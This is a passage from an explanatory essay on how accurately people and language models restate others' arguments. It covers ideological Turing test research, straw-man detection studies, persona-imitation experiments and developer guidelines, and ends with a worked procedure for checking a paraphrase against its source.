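| Leavers (for Brexit) | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |

Brand and colleagues see this as evidence of high mutual understanding, and the averages are close. But the pass mark depended on how much each group liked its own side's reasons. Vegans liked theirs a lot, so an imitation needed a 6 ("agree"), while non-vegans were lukewarm about theirs, so a 4 ("neither agree nor disagree") was enough. Under a second criterion that always required agreement, only 32% of the vegans' imitations passed.

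The pass rates also don't measure accuracy. Some genuine reasons fall below their own side's average too, so an imitation can fail without being a straw man. Conversely, the researchers made some imitations more acceptable by removing insults and changing them to the first person. One participant had imagined a vaccine opponent as one of "those idiots" who expect to become magnetic, but raters saw the caricature without the insult: "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me."

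People who often read about a topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass. Those who passed tended to think better of their opponents, though the study can't show which caused which.

In *The straw man effect* (2022), Yeomans rewarded supporters and opponents of the American health care law known as Obamacare for describing the most common arguments on both sides, then used software to compare these imitations with genuine arguments. Participants had only a limited ability to imitate their opponents or to tell genuine arguments from imitations. Politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side's arguments, but not the other side's.

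The imitations in Yeomans's study were generally less extreme than the real arguments, though one might expect a straw man to be more extreme. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Brand and colleagues asked whether people agreed with a reason, and a mild reason is easy to agree with even if few people on that side would have given it. The studies also covered different countries and issues.

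### Whether readers notice a distortion

Readers judge restatements better when they can see what the speaker said. In three experiments, Younis showed people six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two reasons for one charity. Speaker B then argued for the other, after restating A's reasons accurately, distorting them in the same number of words, or not restating them. Readers found B less trustworthy and reasonable when B distorted A's reasons.

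These readers could see A's own words, which someone reading a model's summary usually cannot. They may also have been paying more attention than usual. Younis describes an earlier experiment by George Bizer and colleagues in which a fictional election candidate used a straw man. The straw man made no difference overall, but it helped the candidate when readers believed the election was in a distant state and so had little reason to read closely.

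Wording also affects how readers judge a distortion. In experiments in French by Jennifer Schumann and colleagues, readers found a straw man less acceptable when the critic introduced it with *puisque* ("since"). The researchers suggest that the word alerts readers that the critic may be attributing a view to someone else. If so, errors may be harder to notice in a summary that omits phrases such as "the speaker argues that".

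### What the human results say about models

Scholars also misstate their sources. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled studies that compared claims in medical articles with the sources cited for them. About 17% of the citations were inaccurate, and roughly half of those errors were serious.

That figure isn't comparable with a model's error rate because the tasks differ too much. A scholar usually cites a source for one claim, chosen because it helps an argument, whereas a model that summarises a paper has to choose among all its claims. In a fair comparison, people and models would restate the same texts and the same judges would assess the results. Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison of models with medical experts came close, but it covered older models and unusually careful experts.

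The human results can't show whether current models restate arguments better or worse than people do, but they do give a reason to check human restatements too. They also suggest that a second reader who hasn't seen the source may catch few errors, since Yeomans's participants struggled to tell real arguments from imitations even on a familiar issue.

### Versions of these tests for language models

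The nearest thing to an ideological Turing test of a model concerns groups of people instead of political positions. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) had GPT-4 answer as a member of a group, then compared its answers with those of actual members and those of outsiders imitating them. The researchers turned the answers into vectors and found the closest member's answer and the closest outsider's answer to each of GPT-4's. In many cases, GPT-4's answer was closer to the outsider's than to the member's.

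They suggest that text naming a group is more often written about the group than by its members. For example, other people often write about people with impaired vision. The same could happen with opinions. A model asked what vegans believe might draw on years of complaints about vegans and give an answer that sounds right mainly to people who aren't vegan. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and similar vectors don't show whether members of a group would accept what it wrote.

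In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could pass for a particular person. They gave it ten years of private messages from one of the paper's authors. Friends and colleagues of this author then chatted with two hidden participants and guessed which one was the author. When the participants were the model and a friend imitating the author, the judges chose the model in 7 of 10 rounds. When they were the model and the real author, the judges chose the author in 13 of 20. Random guessing could easily have produced either result.

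The conversations, about problems such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, tested whether the model sounded like the author. A model can do that while inventing the author's reasons. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe earlier work in which judges who knew the person were much harder to fool than strangers, so a paraphrase that convinces a casual reader may not convince the speaker's colleagues.

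The same paper also reports a result from Peng and colleagues, who tested models that imitate individuals based on their answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the models' answers and the people's own was only 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is a reason not to let a model fill a gap in an argument with its guess at what the speaker would think, even when it has a long record of the speaker's opinions.

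Models are also poor substitutes for the speaker in judging whether a summary is faithful. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, when general-purpose models rated only how well a summary represented one person's opinion, the best correlations with that person's own ratings were about 0.30 to 0.35. Individual ratings are erratic, which limits how high the correlation could be, but it is still too low for a model's rating to replace asking the person.

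A better test would have speakers judge restatements of their own arguments, some by models and some by people, without knowing which were which. It would need to include a few restatements with planted errors and a few that made the argument stronger than the speaker had. Otherwise researchers could not tell whether a speaker who approved a restatement had read it carefully.

### Limits of the speaker's verdict

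A speaker who reads a paraphrase may judge whether they agree with it instead of whether they said or implied it. The committee member might well believe that small trials miss side effects, and so agree with the paraphrase, without having suggested that at the meeting. Walton holds that a person's commitments depend on the type of conversation they were supposed to be having, so neither a private belief nor a later change of mind settles what the speaker was committed to at the time.

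Speakers also disown things they did convey. If the remark about 120 people causes trouble with the manufacturer, the committee member may insist, "I never said that was too few." That is literally true, and a speaker may withdraw an implication. But the withdrawal is a new statement, so an accurate account would say that the speaker implied 120 was too few and later denied meaning it. If the account dropped the implication because of the denial, speakers could change the record of what they had said.

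Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, argues that people can accept a straw man of their own view if they have formulated it only vaguely or have forgotten part of the reasoning that led them to it. She thinks this is especially likely in adversarial argument, but it can also happen in cooperative discussion. A confident, well-written paraphrase from a model could mislead someone in the same way when they are trying to remember a meeting from six months ago.

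Some speakers accept a restatement that improves on what they said. Lee McIntyre, for instance, judged a half-invented quotation to be consistent with his work. A checker can reduce this problem by showing the speaker both a plain version and an improved one and asking which is closer to what they said.

A summary that accurately reports only a speaker's worst argument (a weak man) is unfair, but the speaker could still approve every sentence of it, so they also have to consider what it leaves out. A speaker who doesn't object hasn't necessarily approved the summary. Many users of the debating website Habermolt, for example, may never have read the opinions written in their names.

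### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes a standard close to the ideological Turing test. Claude should be able to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognise and endorse. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec require models to describe significant views on disputed questions fairly and give them attention in proportion to their support.

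These passages concern positions that many people hold. The companies' general rules on honesty would cover a false claim about what one person said, but "make the strongest case" is the wrong instruction for reporting that person's argument. Someone who asks for the best argument for delaying a drug's approval wants every good reason, while someone who asks what the committee member argued wants only the one reason the member gave. A model that adds the other reasons builds an iron man, a stronger argument than the member made.

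Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025. Models received pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, and a language model graded whether the two answers were equally good. This can show whether a model treats one side worse than the other. But two answers that distorted both sides equally could still score well, and Anthropic did not ask people on either side whether they recognised their own views in the answers.

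### A procedure for checking a paraphrase

A reader with the source text can check a paraphrase in six steps. For a long summary, it makes sense to start with the claims the reader plans to repeat or criticise.

1. List each claim that the paraphrase attributes to the speaker. Include reasons, motives and predictions, and the links between claims, such as "because". Look for motives in single verbs too, such as "stalling" or "admits".
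2. Find the passage that supports each claim, and read what comes before and after it. If the paraphrase uses quotation marks, the words must match and the named person must have said them.
3. Decide whether the passage states the claim, entails it, implies it in context, merely leaves it open or contradicts it.
4. Mark inferences as inferences, with wording such as "this implies" or "the argument seems to assume". Delete claims that the passage merely leaves open, or present them as someone else's idea.
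5. Compare strength and scope. Check whether "may" has become "does", whether one case has become a rule, and whether a condition or concession has disappeared.
6. Ask the speaker about anything important that the text does not decide.

People often disagree at the third step, even after training. If the result is important, a second reader should classify the claims without seeing the first reader's answers. Where the two disagree, the claim is probably too unclear to attribute without qualification.

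Here is the committee member's remark again: "We should wait for the second trial before approving this drug, because the first enrolled only 120 people." Suppose a model paraphrases it as "The speaker opposes approving the drug now, because small trials cannot reveal dangerous side effects, and will support approval after the second trial." The first four steps give these results:

| Claim attributed to the speaker | Passage | Support | Action |
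|---|---|---|---|
| The committee should not approve the drug now | "We should wait for the second trial" | Entailed | Keep |
| The first trial was too small to justify approval | "because the first enrolled only 120 people" | Implied | Keep, but mark as implied |
| Small trials cannot reveal dangerous side effects | None | Merely compatible | Delete, or ask |
| The speaker will support approval after the second trial | "before approving this drug" | Unclear | Delete, or ask |

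The reader gets the second claim, which the model's sentence doesn't state outright, by removing the unsupported part of "small trials cannot reveal dangerous side effects". In the fifth step, the reader finds two more faults in that phrase. It turns a remark about one trial into a rule about small trials, and "cannot" is stronger than anything the speaker said.

A corrected version would read, "The speaker wants to wait for the second trial before approving the drug, because the first enrolled only 120 people. This implies that 120 is too few to justify approval."

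Two questions remain for the speaker, and their wording should not suggest an answer. Someone who hadn't thought about side effects might still say yes if asked "Were you worried about side effects?" The first question could instead be "What concerned you about the size of the first trial?" and the second "What should the committee do once the second trial reports?"

If the speaker replies that side effects were the concern, the summary can include the sentence "Asked afterwards, the speaker said that the concern was side effects." This keeps the later answer separate from the original remark, so nobody will search the minutes for a warning that isn't there. If the speaker doesn't reply, the summary should leave the concern unspecified.
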